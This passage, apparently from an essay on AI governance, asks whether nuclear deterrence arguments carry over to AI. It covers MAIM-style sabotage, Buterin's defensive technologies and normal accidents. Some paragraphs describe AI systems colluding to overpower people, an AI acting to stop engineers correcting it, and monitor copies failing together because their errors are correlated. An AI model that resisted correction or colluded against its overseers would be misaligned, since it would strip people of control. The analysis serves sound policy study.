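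Alexander accepts that Altman's plan makes sense if progress is slow and control is easy. He also isn't especially worried about nuclear-armed states, remarking that countries from Israel to North Korea now have nuclear weapons and that things are "pretty okay". So he could agree with much of what Waltz says about states and still oppose giving everyone the bomb.

*A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* disputes his premise about speed, arguing that AI systems need knowledge of the world as well as computing power, and that acquiring this knowledge takes time. The first human-level systems would also be hard to hide, because they would use so many resources, and governments could use other AI systems to find them. Events since 2015 partly support this view. AI has improved quickly, but over years rather than a month, and several companies have systems of similar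 ability. Whether people can control much stronger systems is a separate question. OpenAI itself no longer publishes its most capable models.

In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a version of the argument that relies on defence. He proposed speeding up technologies that protect people without making attacks easier, such as secure software, air filters and early detection of new diseases. Altman's argument needs good actors to stop bad ones, whereas filters and secure software would work even against an attacker whom nobody can identify or deter. They could therefore help against Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, which threats of punishment cannot deter.

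Buterin's 2025 reply to *AI 2027* is probably the best recent statement of the hopeful view. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a scenario in which an AI system kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases. Buterin objected that the scenario gives the leading AI almost unlimited powers by 2030 while everybody else's defences hardly improve. He argued that if the best AI can cover the countryside with factories by then, the second best should at least be able to help put sensors and air filters in buildings. He therefore wants other developers to stay close behind the leader.

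This depends on defenders getting the new tools in time and using them. An attacker needs to release a disease only once, while defenders have to fit filters in millions of buildings, and somebody has to pay for that before the danger is obvious. Buterin himself feared in 2023 that the strongest AI might pull ahead of the rest. He had seen how easily power over the Ethereum network became concentrated, even though its designers had tried hard to keep it spread out.

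Rivalry among AI systems might also fail to protect people, even if no system ever dominated. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that sufficiently advanced systems could predict one another's behaviour well enough to cooperate, so people could no longer play them off against each other. The systems might overpower people even without cooperating, just as Spanish conquistadors conquered Mexico and Peru while fighting one another.

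### What deterrence would need from AI

Waltz's argument about states requires an attacker with something to lose, a victim that can tell who attacked, retaliation that a first strike cannot prevent, and a slow spread of the weapons. Each of these conditions is less certain for AI.

Most people who use AI have a great deal to lose, and the threat of prison deters them as it does now. It would not deter the apocalyptic residual. It is harder to judge whether threats would deter an AI system acting on its own. Alexander thinks a powerful one might have drives that nobody intended and might act to stop engineers from correcting it. The threat of switching it off could then influence what it did, but only while people could still carry it out.

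Investigators may be able to identify the largest developers, if their use of computing power reveals them. This works less well for someone who downloads a published model and runs it privately. Lieber and Press think investigators could trace a terrorist's bomb because so few states could have supplied it. If thousands of people have the same model, knowing that it carried out an attack does little to narrow down the suspects.

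Whether rivals can retaliate depends on how far ahead the attacker is. In Alexander's fast scenario, the leading AI might become strong enough to disable its rivals before they could respond. In Buterin's scenario, the rivals are close enough behind to protect themselves. This disagreement is much like the one among nuclear strategists over whether a force could survive a first strike.

AI spreads much faster than anything Waltz had in mind. It took about 60 years for ten states to build nuclear weapons, but once a company publishes a model, anyone with suitable computers can have a copy the same day, and the company cannot take the copies back. In Alexander's account, the careless developer needs only to download the careful developer's work and run it.

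### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former CEO of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then CEO of the data company Scale AI, would apply deterrence to a few states and keep everyone else away from the most dangerous AI systems. They reject giving everyone powerful AI so that good users can check bad ones. Attacking with engineered diseases, they argue, is much easier than defending against them. They want governments to track advanced computer chips and protect the most capable models from theft.

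"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts a standoff among the great powers called mutual assured AI malfunction, named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that built an AI far beyond human ability might be able to dominate the others, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Its rivals would have reason to stop the project in either case. They could spy on it, then secretly corrupt its training runs, then openly attack its computers, and finally bomb its data centres or power stations. If each state expects this response, none should try to race ahead.

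Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. It threatens to take away a capability before a state has finished building it, rather than to punish the state after it attacks. That is preventive attack, a danger that Waltz thought would pass once new nuclear states had a few weapons. Israel's raids on reactors in Iraq and Syria are a better precedent than the standoff between American and Soviet submarines.

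Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticized the scheme in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). They doubt that states could reliably detect and sabotage one another's projects in time, since developers can disperse or protect their computers. A state that believed its rival was close to a decisive lead would also have a strong reason to attack early, so the scheme might cause the conflict it is meant to prevent.

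MIRI's David Abecassis raised a related problem in *Refining MAIM* (2025). Deterrence works only if states know which actions will bring an attack and can see when a rival takes one. It is unclear which step in AI development should trigger an attack. If AI systems begin to improve themselves quickly, the decisive stage might be over before anyone responded. Abecassis would therefore set the threshold much earlier, at activities outsiders can observe.

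Suppose a rival's spies have a 10 per cent chance each month of discovering a secret project. The project then has a 28 per cent chance of staying hidden for a year, but a 73 per cent chance for three months. If AI speeds up AI research, projects get shorter and the threat of sabotage weakens. A second rival with equally good spies of its own would cut the chance of staying hidden for a year to about 8 per cent. More states would therefore make any one project harder to hide, but they would also mean more projects to watch.

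More states also make it more likely that one will block a useful project, a form of the unilateralist's curse that Bostrom and colleagues describe. In their model, if four rival governments separately judge a harmless and worthwhile project with a value of +1, there is a 50 per cent chance that at least one will think it dangerous enough to sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's case for deterrence by sabotage is therefore more convincing for two or three great powers than for ten.

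### Accidents among connected systems

Sagan's argument about accidents applies to AI more easily than Waltz's argument about deterrence does, because it concerns organizations and machinery and does not depend on what an attacker wants. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, applied Perrow's theory of normal accidents to AI in *Regulating for "Normal AI Accidents"* (2018). Even AI systems that do only one task often have the features that worried Perrow. They connect to other systems, they react faster than people can, and their operators cannot readily see why they produce a given result. Competition also pushes companies and armies to deploy these systems quickly. Maas concluded that some large failures would spread from system to system before anyone could contain them.

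Automated trading has already produced a failure of this kind. On 6 May 2010, trading programs reacted to one another's sales, and American share prices fell by about 9 per cent before recovering most of the loss within the hour. Nobody intended the crash, and no threat of punishment would have prevented it.

This is a problem for Altman's proposal. AI systems that watch and restrain one another would have to be connected and act quickly, a combination that Perrow thought made accidents hard to stop. A false alarm in one system could set off a response in the next, just as a wrongly wired klaxon in Wisconsin turned an alarm about a bear into a warning of war.

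### Whether many AI systems are many actors

Each of the nine nuclear-armed states is an independent actor, meaning that it can use its weapons without anyone else's consent. A thousand copies of one AI model may not amount to a thousand independent actors. They have been through the same training, so they may share the same blind spots, and a situation that leads one copy to do something harmful may lead many of the others to do it too.

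Copies of an AI system are poor checks on one another if they make the same mistakes. If n copies vote on whether an action is dangerous, and the correlation between the errors of any two is ρ, the vote is about as reliable as one among n/(1+(n−1)ρ) independent systems. With a correlation of 0.1, ten copies are equivalent to about five independent systems, and a thousand are equivalent to about ten, which is the upper limit for any number of copies.

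Correlation also changes the danger from the copies. Suppose each of 10,000 AI systems has a one in 10,000 chance of becoming hostile. If they are independent, the chance that at least one becomes hostile is 63 per cent, but the other systems would probably far outnumber the hostile ones. If they are identical copies that either all become hostile or all don't, the chance falls to 0.01 per cent, but nothing would be left to stop them. Altman's argument works only if the systems are independent, even though the average number of hostile systems is one in both cases.

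Companies could get more independent checks by using models from different developers to monitor one another, but these models may still share some faults because developers often train on similar data with similar methods. Users' motives vary much more, and a model that does what its users ask gives each of them a new ability. There could therefore be millions of people who might misuse AI and fewer than ten independent systems available to stop them.
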